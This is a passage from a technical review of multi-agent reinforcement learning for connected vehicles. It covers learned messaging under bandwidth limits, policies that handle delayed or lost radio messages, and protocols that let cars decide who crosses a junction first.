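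Importance depends on what the receiver has observed, so a sender cannot compute it in advance. VIL2C therefore trains a network, ResoNet, using global information from the simulator. In operation, ResoNet chooses the split from the sender's own observations and the state of its channels.

The receiver has a choice too: how long to wait. Each time a message arrives, it recomputes its action probabilities and stops waiting when their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls to a threshold:

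$$H\left(P(a \mid \bar{m}_i, m_i)\right) \le I$$

Here $m_i$ is the receiver's own encoded observation and $\bar{m}_i$ the messages it has received so far. With two actions and a threshold of 0.5 bits, a car that gives Go a probability of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits and keeps waiting, while one that gives it 0.95 has an entropy of 0.29 bits and acts. The car then signals the senders to stop, which frees the channel. A cap limits how long it can wait. A policy can be confident and wrong, which is dangerous on the road. The car behind the lorry might reach 0.95 for Go because its own lane is clear, and stop listening just before the warning arrives.

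Zhang and colleagues tested VIL2C on games in which four predators chased two faster prey, four agents spread out over four landmarks, and teams of five fought in the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents continued their previous action while they waited for messages. In the first two games, VIL2C performed almost as well as a version in which every message arrived instantly. In the chase, a method that split resources equally and always waited for a fixed time did worse than agents that did not communicate at all, so waiting hurt performance more than the messages helped.

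For StarCraft II, Zhang and colleagues also removed each component in turn. Each win rate is an average over 32 games.

| Faction | Full VIL2C | Without adaptive waiting | Without resource allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 55% | 35% | 28% |
| Protoss | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| Zerg | 48% | 28% | 41% |

Both components helped in every case, although the smallest gap, 48% against 41%, is about two games. VIL2C also lost less performance than the other methods as bandwidth and power decreased.

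How much of this would carry over to driving depends on the source of the delay. VIL2C speeds up transmission, but most of a status message's delay on LTE-V2X is the wait for its slot. The simulated channel has no such wait, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not model network congestion. VIL2C would help more with large messages sent to one recipient, such as the 25.6 kB of object vectors, which take at least 11 ms to send even when they use the whole LTE-V2X channel.

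### Vectors that engineers cannot read

Lei and colleagues observe that studies of learned communication often reduce the radio channel to a limit on the size or number of messages, or on who may send. More realistic simulators and tests with real radios can fix this simplification. Learned messages are also difficult to interpret, which is a harder problem because it comes from the method itself.

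A status message has named fields with units, so after a crash an investigator can compare the speed a car broadcast with the speed in its log. An investigator can't check the 128 numbers that an IntNet car sends about its surroundings this way, because they are meaningful only to networks that trained together. Retraining the encoder changes what the numbers mean, so every car would have to update at once. To standardize these messages, a standards body would have to freeze the network that produces the vector as well as fix the vector's length. Hao and colleagues list the lack of a standard representation among the obstacles to cooperative driving, even for perception features, which at least describe identifiable objects.

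Some designs are partly readable. IntNet's fingerprints and intentions make up 15 of its 143 numbers, and each of the 15 is the probability of a named action. An engineer can check whether a car that gave braking a 90% probability did brake. SparseCoop, the winning perception entry in the competition, attaches an explicit box to each object's vector, with the object's position, size, speed and direction. Liu and colleagues describe research in which agents choose from a fixed vocabulary of discrete tokens. The tokens remained useful over noisy channels and even between partners that had not trained together.

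Learned selection is easiest to justify for large messages, with status messages left in a fixed format and on a regular schedule. Sending object vectors instead of a dense map saves about 400 Mbit/s per car, and choosing which objects to send could save more. A gate that suppressed 60% of a car's status messages would save only about 14 kbit/s, and its neighbours could no longer treat a missing message as a sign of trouble. For a car that sends object vectors at 2 Mbit/s, readable status messages add about 1% to the load.

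## Learning to act on late or missing messages

Even on a well-managed channel, a driving policy has to act on data that are often 100 ms old, and several hundred milliseconds old after a few lost messages. Engineers who write controllers by hand allow for this delay by setting longer headways. A trained policy could also learn how traffic usually changes during the delay, but late data violate an assumption behind the standard training algorithms.

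### Why delay breaks the Markov property

A Dec-POMDP assumes the Markov property, which lets a policy choose good actions from the present state alone. When messages are delayed, the policy receives an earlier state, and what happens next also depends on what the car has done since.

When a car's position and speed reach its policy late, the policy can receive the same input for different current states. Suppose the delay is 0.4 seconds and the latest reading puts the car 20 metres from the stop line at 10 m/s. If the car has accelerated at 3 m/s² since that reading, it is now 15.8 metres from the line at 11.2 m/s and would need 12.5 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s². If it has instead been braking at 5 m/s², it is 16.4 metres away at 8 m/s and needs only 6.4 metres.

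A policy that treats an old reading as current also tends to overreact. It brakes, the readings show no effect for 0.4 seconds, it brakes harder, and the car ends up too slow. *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work showing that ignoring delay can make a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

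### The repair for one vehicle

If the delay is always $k$ steps and the car is alone, the missing information is the list of its own actions since the reading. The policy therefore receives

$$x_t = (s_{t-k},\ a_{t-k},\ \ldots,\ a_{t-1})$$

At the next step, the reading $s_{t-k+1}$ arrives. Its probabilities depend only on $s_{t-k}$ and $a_{t-k}$, which are both in $x_t$. The car drops $a_{t-k}$ from the list and adds $a_t$. So $x_{t+1}$ depends only on $x_t$ and $a_t$, which restores the Markov property. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car in the example needs its last four actions, which show whether it has been accelerating or braking.

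The same method works when the delay is in the engine or brakes. The policy receives the current state plus the $k$ commands waiting in a queue, and each new command joins the end of the queue. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that observation delay and action delay are mathematically equivalent. They also prove that a policy acting without delay on this enlarged state produces the same process as that policy acting with delay on the original state, so ordinary algorithms can train it.

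Adding recent actions to the delayed state restores the Markov property but does not remove the delay. If a pedestrian stepped into the road 0.2 seconds ago and the state is older than that, neither the state nor the list of actions contains this. Longer lists also make learning harder, because five possible actions give 625 sequences of four steps and 390,625 of eight. Real delays are rarely a whole number of steps. One approximation replaces the two commands in force during a step with a single "virtual" command, so a policy that decides every 100 ms can handle a 150 ms delay.

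### Why it is not enough for several vehicles

With $N$ vehicles, the next state depends on all their actions. If vehicle $i$ has a delay of $k_i$ steps, the state that restores the Markov property is an element of

$$\mathcal{X} = S \times A_1^{k_1} \times \cdots \times A_N^{k_N}$$

This contains every vehicle's recent actions, but each car knows only its own. Another car might have accelerated at 3 m/s² or braked at 8 m/s² during the past 0.4 seconds. These two cases differ by 0.9 metres in position and 4.4 m/s in speed. If three other cars each chose among five actions at each of four steps, there are 244 million combinations that the car cannot rule out from its own actions.

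A message listing a car's recent actions also arrives late, so it omits what the car did during the delay. A message listing the car's planned actions can fill this gap if the plan extends beyond the delay and the car follows it. A car whose brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond has already chosen the commands that determine its braking for the next 0.3 seconds, and could broadcast them. This is another reason for cars in a platoon to broadcast commanded rather than measured acceleration.

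Chen and colleagues use centralised training instead. The critic, which runs only in the simulator, receives every vehicle's list of actions, while each vehicle's policy receives only its own. This makes learning more stable, but the policy still lacks the missing information when the vehicle is on the road.

Chen and colleagues tested the method at a simulated junction where four cars, one from each direction, all turn left. The cars start about 50 metres from the centre at 10 m/s. Chen and colleagues estimated the total delay at 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, mostly from the sensors (0.1 to 0.3 seconds) and from the engine and brakes (0.3 to 0.6 seconds). They put the radio's share at about 1 ms, a figure measured for DSRC under good conditions. The delay-aware cars learned to cross without crashing with delays of both 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. At 0.8 seconds, cars that trained with the same delay but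 without the action list succeeded in less than 40% of runs.

The benefit depends on the delay. In a game where three slow predators chase a faster prey, Chen and colleagues measured how many catches per episode each feature added against the weakest prey. At a delay of 0.2 seconds, the pooled critic added 5.8 catches and the action list added 2.3. At 0.6 seconds, the critic added 5.2 and the list added 8.5. In one other game, a policy without the list did slightly better at delays below 0.2 seconds, because the list enlarges the state and makes training harder. Direct radio links usually have delays in that range, so the list is more useful for slow sensors and brakes than for the radio.

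### Age and memory

Radio delay varies from message to message, so a fixed-length list does not suit it well. The simplest remedy is to add the age of each record to the policy's input. Status messages contain a time stamp, and satellite receivers keep the cars' clocks synchronized, so the receiving car can calculate the age by subtraction. The policy can then learn to rely on a record that is 50 ms old and to leave more room around a car whose record is 500 ms old. If designers first extrapolate each position at constant speed, the network only has to learn the remaining error.

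Another remedy is a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary $h$ of everything it has received. A common type updates the summary as

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

where $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate summary that includes the newest input, and $z_t$, between 0 and 1, is a learned gate that decides how much of the old summary to replace. Suppose that messages 100 ms apart put another car's speed at 14, 13.5 and 13 m/s, and that the next three are lost. A policy that keeps only the last record assumes 13 m/s. A policy with memory can infer that the car is braking at 5 m/s² and estimate 11 m/s after 0.4 seconds.

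Memory can also hold the car's own past actions without a designer having to fix $k$ in advance. Its weaknesses are that the network also learns the message timing of its training environment and that an engineer cannot easily check what it remembers. *MARL-CC* (Taghavi and Vahidi, 2025) serves the same purpose more explicitly. Each vehicle maintains a belief, a probability distribution over possible traffic states. It projects the belief forward in time with a model of vehicle motion and corrects it when a measurement arrives.

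### Sending intentions that stay useful

A car's acceleration may change within 100 ms, but its intention to turn left usually lasts for several seconds. Song, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, use this to make late messages more useful. Each agent sends a learned "intent" vector with a summary of its observations and a time stamp. Two training terms shape the vector:

1. A second network has to predict the sender's next few actions from the vector, so the vector must contain information about the future.
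2. A continuity term rewards similar vectors at neighbouring time steps, so an old vector still resembles the current one.

The receiver weights messages by attention, comparing its own intent with each sender's, and then reduces the weight of old ones:

$$\hat{\alpha}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_T^{\Delta t}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the number of steps since the sender created the message. With $\gamma_T = 0.9$, a message that is five steps old keeps 59% of its weight.

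Song and colleagues trained the agents without delay and then tested them with delays in the strategy game StarCraft II. They used six battle scenarios and four delay settings: a constant three or five steps, and random delays averaging three or five steps. CoDe had the highest win rate in 20 of the 24 combinations. In one scenario with a constant delay of five steps, it won 87% of battles, while the next-best method, TarMAC, won 33%. CoDe did slightly worse with constant delays than with random ones. Song and colleagues attribute this to the discount, which reduces all weights equally when all messages are equally old, so the agents rely more on themselves.

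Removing the two training terms hardly changed CoDe's performance without delay but noticeably reduced it with delay. This is good evidence that the stable intent vector makes late messages usable. CoDe still performed poorly with longer delays because it predicts only a limited number of future actions.

Two features could cause trouble on the road. Song and colleagues designed the attention so that agents with similar intents would attend to each other, but a car at a junction most needs information from cars whose paths conflict with its own. The continuity term also discourages sudden changes in the vector, including those caused by an emergency stop. A car using such a method should send a separate, readable warning when it brakes hard.

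### Learning how long to wait

A car can also wait for a late message before acting. In VIL2C, the receiver stops waiting once its policy is confident enough. *DACOM* (Yuan, Chung and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a network called TimeNet to set the waiting time in advance, based on the agent's observations and recent delays on its links. When the time is up, the agent acts on the messages that have arrived and uses the most recent earlier message from each of the other agents. The critic evaluates the waiting time together with the action, so training penalises waiting that delays a necessary reaction. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres during a 50 ms wait.

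DACOM can learn to wait longer for messages when a car's own view is poor. In its junction test, one of four cars could observe a 20-by-20-metre area, and the others only 5 by 3 metres. The mean delay was 10% of a decision step, or 10 ms for a policy that decides every 100 ms. Without communication, more cars reached their destinations than with DACOM, but many more collided. Another method, ATOC, had fewer collisions than DACOM, but clearly fewer cars arrived in time.

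Yuan and colleagues state that DACOM does not outperform existing methods when the mean delay is below 10% or above 70% of a step, which puts the junction test at the edge of the useful range. In the predator game, communication was nearly useless above 70%. An LTE-V2X link with a mean latency of about 50 ms would be well inside the range for a policy that decides every 100 ms, since the delay would be about 50% of a step. But TimeNet can choose a good waiting time only if the message is on its way. If the radio has lost the message, the car gains nothing by waiting, and it cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one until the waiting time ends.

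Yuan and colleagues also show that ignoring delay reduces performance more when messages pass through a central point. In their analysis, the loss grows with the mean delay $\lambda$ when agents communicate directly and with $2\lambda$ when a central node collects and returns the messages. A junction run by an RSU has a better view but is subject to this larger loss if delay is ignored.

### DCT-MARL: changing whom to listen to

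*DCT-MARL* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses delay and loss together for a platoon. Each follower's state contains its position, speed and acceleration, its last command, and the delay of the newest information it has received, which it calculates from the time stamp. The measured delay is probably a more useful addition than the last command, which covers a delay of only one step and is therefore a shortened version of the action list. The last command is also the follower's own, while the main uncertainty is what the vehicle ahead has done.

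To deal with loss, each vehicle changes which other vehicles it listens to. This works in four steps:

1. During training, the critic estimates how much vehicle $i$'s choice of action would change if it took vehicle $j$'s action into account.
2. If the change is large enough, the algorithm labels the link from $j$ to $i$ as worth using.
3. A small network learns to predict these labels from what vehicle $i$ can observe, because the critic is not available on the road.
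4. Learned gates then open a limited number of links among the vehicles whose messages are arriving.

Closer vehicles receive more weight. If $j$ is one of the vehicles that $i$ can currently hear, its weight is

$$\omega_j = \frac{2^{-|i-j|}}{\sum_l 2^{-|i-l|}}$$

For the third follower in a platoon of six, the vehicles directly ahead and directly behind each get 31%. If the message from the vehicle directly ahead is lost, the vehicle directly behind gets 44% and the next one ahead gets only 22%. This is a questionable choice for emergency braking, where the vehicles ahead matter most, unless the learned parts of the network correct for it.

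The reward penalises gap and speed errors with a weight of 1 each, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) with 0.1, and any shortfall below a minimum safe gap with 10. The printed jerk formula has a minus sign that would reward jerky driving, but this is presumably a misprint, since the trained platoon drove smoothly.

Xu and colleagues simulated one leader and five followers on a kilometre of motorway. The leader copied stop-and-go traffic recorded on a Californian motorway. Each vehicle sent 190 bytes every 100 ms over a 10 MHz channel with random fading. The paper does not report the resulting delays or loss rates. Conditions were probably mild unless the simulation included messages from other traffic, because the six vehicles drove close together and used very little of the channel.

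DCT-MARL was compared with four methods. DWOC is a conventional optimisation method that weights vehicles by link quality. D³PG is a learned single-agent method that also adapts its links and received the same delay information as DCT-MARL. DEC-MARL adds past commands to the state but always receives messages from the same vehicles. LEB-MARL learns which vehicles to receive messages from but ignores link quality. The error index combines squared errors in gap and relative speed, so lower is better, while a higher comfort score is better.

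| Method | Error, first follower | Error, last follower | Comfort, first follower | Comfort, last follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWOC | 0.109 | 0.312 | 0.512 | 0.302 |
| D³PG | 0.097 | 0.221 | 0.643 | 0.548 |
| DEC-MARL | 0.114 | 0.279 | 0.681 | 0.505 |
| LEB-MARL | 0.103 | 0.221 | 0.739 | 0.629 |
| DCT-MARL | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.827 | 0.775 |

DCT-MARL's advantage over DEC-MARL was largest at the back of the platoon, where its error was 63% lower. Since DEC-MARL already uses past commands, the gain must come from the measured delay, the gates or other differences in training. No run removed only one of these, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

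Xu and colleagues call their error index "string stability", but it measures something different. In a string-stable platoon, a disturbance shrinks as it passes back, whereas the error grew from the first follower to the last under every method, by about 20% with DCT-MARL. Their list of simulation parameters omits the time headway, which a reader needs to judge how much delay the platoon should tolerate. The simulated vehicles learn about one another only by radio. A real follower with radar would keep measuring the gap to the vehicle ahead when messages fail, so the gates might help less.

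### Cruise control with a full action list

*Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies Chen and colleagues' method to a platoon. Liu, Wang and colleagues convert all delays into a number of steps between choosing a command and carrying it out, and give each vehicle its full list of pending commands. The policy also sets the gains of a simple car-following formula, which calculates a safe acceleration from the gap and the relative speed. They report better safety and stability than the baselines for several delays and platoon sizes.

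| | Delay-aware cruise control | DCT-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the state | All pending commands | The last command and the measured delay |
| Delay | A fixed number of steps for each vehicle | Varies with the simulated radio channel |
| Lost messages | Not in the model | Simulated |
| Listens to | The vehicles directly ahead and behind | Any vehicle in range, chosen by gates |
| Response to a command | Immediate once the delay is over | Gradual |
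| Protection against short gaps | A filter on the acceleration | A penalty in the reward |

A real platoon needs the full list to handle long, steady delays, such as those of brakes, and the measured delay to handle radio delays that change from one message to the next. Each vehicle could keep a list long enough to cover its slowest actuator and attach an age to every record it receives.

### One delay or a range of delays

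A policy trained with one fixed delay learns to correct for exactly that delay. If it corrects for 100 ms and the record of a car moving at 15 m/s is 400 ms old, it places the car 4.5 metres behind its true position. If the delay is shorter than expected, it places the car too far ahead.

The receiver can easily handle short delays by holding every message until it reaches a fixed age, such as 100 ms, so the delay always matches the one used in training. On LTE-V2X, about 95% of the messages that arrive would do so within 100 ms, and the receiver would treat the rest as lost. However, this makes all data as old as the slowest message the car accepts. In the platoon model with moderate gains, the added delay would raise the minimum headway from about 0.54 to 0.66 seconds.

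The alternative is to draw a new delay and loss rate at random for each training episode, so that the policy maximises its average reward over the whole range. Without the age of its data as an input, the policy must always leave enough room for the longest delay. At 25 m/s, a car covers 10 metres in 400 ms and 2.5 metres in 100 ms. Random delays therefore work best when the policy also receives the measured age, because it can then drive closer when the link is good.

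Rare delays still have little influence on an average. Suppose a policy trains with message ages up to 300 ms, and on the road it receives ten messages a second from each neighbour, with 50 ms latency and independent losses of 10%. Data from any one neighbour are older than 300 ms only about 0.55% of the time, but a car with 20 neighbours has at least one record that old about 10% of the time. Designers can make long gaps more common in training than on the road, so that the policy gets enough practice with them.

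A neural network's output is unpredictable when messages are older than those it was trained on. The car measures a message's age itself, so it can detect this and stop relying on the policy. It could then fall back on its own sensors, keep a longer headway, and assume that a hidden neighbour might do anything physically possible.

### Training assumptions and measured links

The studies that do allow for delay or loss make widely differing assumptions about them.

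| Study | Delay | Lost messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.4 or 0.8 s in total, constant | None |
| Yuan and colleagues, junction test | 10% of a decision step on average | None |
| Song and colleagues | None in training; three or five steps on average in tests | None |
| Xu and colleagues | From a simulated channel, not reported | From a simulated channel, not reported |
| Taghavi and Vahidi | 50 ms on average; 0–100 ms in tests | 5%; 0–30% in tests |
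| Fan and colleagues, robustness test | 30–180 ms | 10–50% |

Taghavi and Vahidi's averages are close to those Abrar and colleagues simulated for LTE-V2X in light traffic. Taghavi and Vahidi's method trained stably with delays up to 80 ms and losses up to 20%. Stable training shows that learning converged, but it is little evidence of how safely the cars drove. Taghavi and Vahidi also prove that the system remains stable if the error caused by delay is small enough, but the proof gives no limit in milliseconds.

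The spread of the delays is less realistic. Taghavi and Vahidi draw delays from a narrow bell curve around 50 ms, whereas LTE-V2X waits are spread over almost the whole 100 ms between messages, so about a fifth of messages would wait more than 80 ms. A car with a late slot keeps it for about five seconds on average, so these long delays would affect many messages in a row. In dense traffic, congestion control could stretch the interval between messages to 320 ms or more, which would make the data far older than the tested delays.

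Simulators also have to fit delays into time steps. Fan and colleagues randomly round delays shorter than their 100 ms step, so a 30 ms delay becomes 100 ms 30% of the time and zero otherwise. This preserves the average but replaces a steady delay with one that varies randomly. Taghavi and Vahidi list time steps of both 100 ms and 50 ms. A 50 ms delay is a whole step at 50 ms, but at 100 ms its effect depends on how the simulator rounds it.

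The largest difference is in how losses cluster. With independent losses of 5%, a link loses three messages in a row about once every 14 minutes and practically never loses 25. Two LTE-V2X cars lose about 25 in a row when they reserve the same millisecond, which happens roughly every four minutes. A training simulator can reproduce this with a channel that switches between a good and a bad state. The survey of communication in MARL by Liu and colleagues describes this type of channel for noise. To match these overlaps, the link would enter the bad state with a probability of about 0.0004 per message and leave it with a probability of 0.04, which gives the same average loss as independent losses of 1%.

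Training on such a channel can teach a car to slow down as the silence from a hidden neighbour lengthens, because driving on at full speed would sometimes end in a simulated collision. It cannot teach the car what the neighbour did during 2.5 seconds of silence. A policy trained with independent message losses almost never encounters a gap that long, so its training gives it no incentive to learn to slow down.

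## Deciding who goes first when vehicles hold different information

A policy that handles old data well can still fail at a junction, because two cars with different data can make sensible decisions that conflict. In the earlier example of the two cars and the lorry, one lost message led each car to calculate that it would arrive first. Sending more messages makes such disagreements rarer but cannot rule them out.

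### The limit on agreement by radio

The classic illustration of this limit is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. Two generals camped on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A sends word to attack at dawn but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends a confirmation. B will not attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so A must confirm that too, and so on without end.

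*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that no plan avoids this. Suppose a plan works once the messenger has delivered $k+1$ messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if it did not arrive, so $k$ messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument shows that the plan would have to work with no messages, which is impossible because B would not know about the attack. As stated in *Common knowledge revisited*, the theorem is that under any correct protocol neither general ever attacks, even when every message arrives.

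The generals lack common knowledge of the plan. To have it, both would need to know the plan, know that both know it, and so on through every further level, and each delivered message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses contrast this with a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they learned it before they met.

Two cars crossing a junction only need to avoid going at the same time, which is easier than the two generals problem, where either both generals must attack or neither. It is safe for both cars to wait, so an engineer can choose a rule that makes a car wait when a message is lost. Some emergency manoeuvres have no such default, for instance when two cars will collide unless both swerve. For these, a convention fixed in advance, such as always swerving right, is more dependable than a last-second exchange of messages.

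### Entering only with permission

Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller (2019), in *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*, build a junction protocol on this principle:

1. A car that wants to cross sends a request to every car that has priority over it and could reach the junction in time. A cloud service supplies the list.
2. Each of those cars predicts when both would occupy the junction. It sends a grant if the times don't overlap and a refusal if they do.
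3. The requesting car enters only after every car on the list has granted its request.
4. A car that has granted a request yields until the other car has left, whether or not it hears anything more.
5. On leaving, the car that crossed sends a release.

| Message lost | The requesting car | The other car |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Waits and asks again | Drives on as usual |
| Grant | Waits and asks again | Yields |
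| Release | Has already left | Yields until position data show that the junction is clear |

Losing any single message doesn't cause both cars to enter. The protocol also discards messages that arrive too late, so a car can't act on an old grant after it has given up and released the other cars.

Waiting for agreement adds a modest delay. Suppose three cars must grant a request, each message has an independent 90% chance of arriving, and a round of request and reply takes 200 ms. All three requests and three replies arrive in 53% of rounds, so the chance of at least one successful round in five is about 98%. Five rounds take one second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres. If it started asking 55 metres from the line, it would still have room to stop gently.

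Deciding when a grant should end is harder. An earlier version of the protocol gave each grant a timer. Casimiro and colleagues removed it because a car may have to stop inside the junction. If the timer ran out while the car was there, the protocol could let another car enter, and only a separate safety system could then prevent a crash. Without a timer, however, one broken-down car can block the junction indefinitely. The safety proof assumes that this does not happen.

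Requests can also block each other. If cars A and B both need permission from C and D, C may grant A's request while D grants B's, and neither A nor B can go. The protocol resolves this by having the car with the newer request withdraw it and let the other go first.

Casimiro and colleagues simulated a car turning left across the path of an oncoming car. They cut the turning car's radio for one to three seconds at three points on its approach and varied the oncoming car's starting distance, running each of the 261 combinations ten times. With only a risk estimator, which brakes when another car seems about to ignore priority, collisions occurred in 34 combinations. With only negotiation there were none, and with both systems there was a collision in one combination, where the radio was cut for three seconds just before the junction. The researchers could not tell whether the cut or a simulation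 error caused it. When the turning car ignored the rules, collisions occurred in all three set-ups.

The rule has other drawbacks. A car can hold only one grant at a time, so fewer cars cross together than the junction could carry. A human driver without a radio cannot grant anything. Long radio gaps seem to be less of a problem. Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017), in *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, designed a related algorithm for an unknown number of failures. Using real data, they found that crossings took only slightly longer even when failures were highly correlated.

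### Reservations and standard messages

A junction manager can issue the grants instead. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a system in which each car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If all the tiles on the path are free when the car needs them, the manager reserves them and sends a confirmation with a start time and an acceleration schedule. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and sends another request.

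A car never enters without a confirmation, so a lost request, confirmation or refusal causes only delay. A lost confirmation wastes capacity because the manager keeps tiles free for a car that has not received permission to use them.

A reservation covers a fixed period, so, like a grant with a timer, it can expire while a broken-down car is still inside the junction. Dresner and Stone have the manager send an emergency-stop message for serious problems. Unlike the other messages, this one is dangerous to lose, because cars that miss it keep their permission to enter.

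Fan and colleagues' comparison included a first-come, first-served controller based on this work, and 1.17% of its vehicles were in collisions. The tested version only ordered cars by arrival, and half the vehicles had human drivers who reserved nothing, so the result isn't evidence against reservations. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes control without a manager for quiet junctions where one is not worth building.

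Standards bodies have begun to define the messages that such schemes need. SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) sets out V2V protocols, system requirements and message sets. ETSI is developing a similar manoeuvre coordination service in Europe, and *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers* proposes extending it so that roadside infrastructure can take part using the same message. For merges that infrastructure directs, SAE combines the infrastructure's instructions with status or agreement messages between the merging vehicles, and provides a test procedure for simulators and test tracks.

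The logical limit still applies with a common message format, so for safety a car that accepts a proposal must keep its promise even if it hears nothing more. This matters particularly if a car accepts only indirectly, by changing the predicted path in its routine broadcasts. If it returned to its old path after a period of silence, the proposing car could be relying on a promise that no longer held.

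Vehicles also take longer to agree in heavy traffic. If manoeuvre messages were subject to the congestion limit for status messages, which can require up to 600 ms between messages, a proposal and its reply could be delayed by a total of 1.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 17 metres in that time.

### What a silent lane might do

Explicit grants need a reply from every relevant car. In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024) instead let each car work out what the others could do. In every round, the car at the front of each lane broadcasts its lane and its intended exit. Priority rotates among the lanes according to a shared clock. Each car lists the moves that higher-priority lanes might make and goes only if its own move is compatible with all of them. If it has heard nothing from a lane, it assumes a car there might make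 any move that doesn't conflict with those already listed.

This rule is safe when transmitters fail, and no other safe protocol using the same messages is strictly better. A strictly better protocol would let through the same cars plus at least one more at the first moment the two protocols differ. If no messages arrive, the rule works like a traffic light run by the clock.

The proof covers failures in which a broadcast reaches every car at the front of a lane or none of them. Real broadcasts often reach only some of these cars, and then the rule can fail. Suppose traffic drives on the right and, in order of priority, a car from the south is turning right, a car from the west is turning left and a car from the north is going straight. The south car's lane also allows going straight. The south and west cars can go together, but the north car should wait for the west car.

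If only the north car misses the south car's broadcast, it has to assume that the south car might go straight. That would block the west car, so the north car enters, expecting the west car to wait. But the west car received the broadcast, so it enters too, and their paths cross.

Alpturer and colleagues believe their techniques extend to receiver failures, but this version would have to change. Each car could assume that every higher-priority car might go, even one that seems blocked. Cars would sometimes wait unnecessarily, but safety would no longer depend on guessing what other cars had received.

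### SIGN-MAPPO: learned requests and a local rule

SIGN-MAPPO, the learned controller from Fan and colleagues, is designed for CAVs that hold different information, and each CAV resolves conflicts for itself. Each one builds its own graph of the traffic from the records it has received. The graph contains up to three vehicles from each of the 12 incoming lanes, and links vehicles whose routes cross as well as the first vehicle in a lane and the one behind it. All CAVs run the same policy network, but its outputs can differ between CAVs because their graphs differ.

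HVs don't transmit their plans, so a small recurrent network predicts them from up to three seconds of recorded motion. It estimates whether the driver is likely to move, whether they are likely to enter the junction within a second, and whether their driving style is aggressive. In a separate test, the network detected 144 of 162 entries, but its results also imply about 173 false alarms. A false alarm usually causes a delay, while after a missed entry, braking may be the only way to prevent a crash.

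Each decision then takes four steps:

1. The policy chooses Stop or Go, and the car broadcasts this choice with its identity and a time stamp. Receivers keep the latest message from each sender.
2. A car that chose Stop stays behind the line. A car that chose Go ranks its own request among the other Go requests it has received.
3. It works down the ranking and keeps each request that doesn't conflict with one it has already kept. If it drops its own, it changes to Stop.
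4. It also changes to Stop if its path conflicts in time with an HV that is in the junction or approaching it fast enough.

If a car has rejected every request and queues remain, it checks the requests again and may release one that passes, to prevent a standstill.

The ranking uses a priority score

$$P = 0.4\,w + 0.3\,q + 0.2\,q_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,(1-d)$$

where $w$ is waiting time, $q$ is the number of vehicles on the car's approach, $q_{\text{adv}}$ compares that number with the busiest conflicting approach, and $d$ is the distance to the line. All four are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

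Every car calculates these scores from its own records, so two cars can rank the same requests differently. Suppose cars A and B are equally close to the line ($d = 0.2$) and have waiting scores of 0.5 and 0.4. A's approach has four vehicles and B's has five, and ten vehicles count as 1. With up-to-date records, B scores 0.50 and A scores 0.49, so B goes first. If A has missed the report of the fifth vehicle on B's approach, it calculates 0.50 for itself and 0.46 for B. Each car then puts itself first and keeps its Go, even though both requests arrived.

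A lost request has a similar effect. A car's check on other CAVs counts only the Go requests it has received, so if the last message it received from another car was Stop, it continues to treat that car as stopping. A missing message can therefore let a car into the junction in SIGN-MAPPO, whereas under the grant rule it keeps the car out. The main protection is that cars repeat the whole procedure every 0.1 seconds, about 40 times over the 55-metre approach at 50 km/h, so most disagreements end before either car reaches the line.

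### What the rule contributes

Late in training, arbitration (the last three steps above) still changed 20–25% of the policy's choices, down from about 40% at the start. Of the final decisions, 12–15% were Go. Arbitration never changes a Stop, so the policy must have chosen Go 32–40% of the time, and arbitration refused about six in ten of those requests. Many refusals probably went to waiting cars that repeated their request every tenth of a second, so not every refusal prevented a crash. Even though training penalised refused requests and pushed the policy to copy arbitration's choices, the policy still could not be trusted to decide alone.

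Fan and colleagues measured the effect of two components by removing them. The main test is the earlier 45-episode comparison, which covered 4,050 vehicles in the traffic simulator SUMO, with equal numbers of hesitant, normal and aggressive human drivers. They tested the prediction of human intentions with 65% hesitant drivers.

| Version | Vehicles that crossed | Vehicles in a collision | Mean crossing time |
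|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, main test | 97.53% | 0.10% | 35.28 s |
| No intention messages, main test | 90.77% | 1.22% | 35.85 s |
| Full system, hesitant drivers | 100% | 0.09% | 43.90 s |
| No prediction of HV intentions, hesitant drivers | 100% | 0.34% | 49.88 s |

Without intention messages, cars could still see one another's positions and speeds but could not compare requests, and about 49 vehicles collided instead of four. Without predictions of human intentions, the policy requested entry at worse moments, and arbitration changed 50% of its choices instead of 35%.

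### Delay and loss in the simulator

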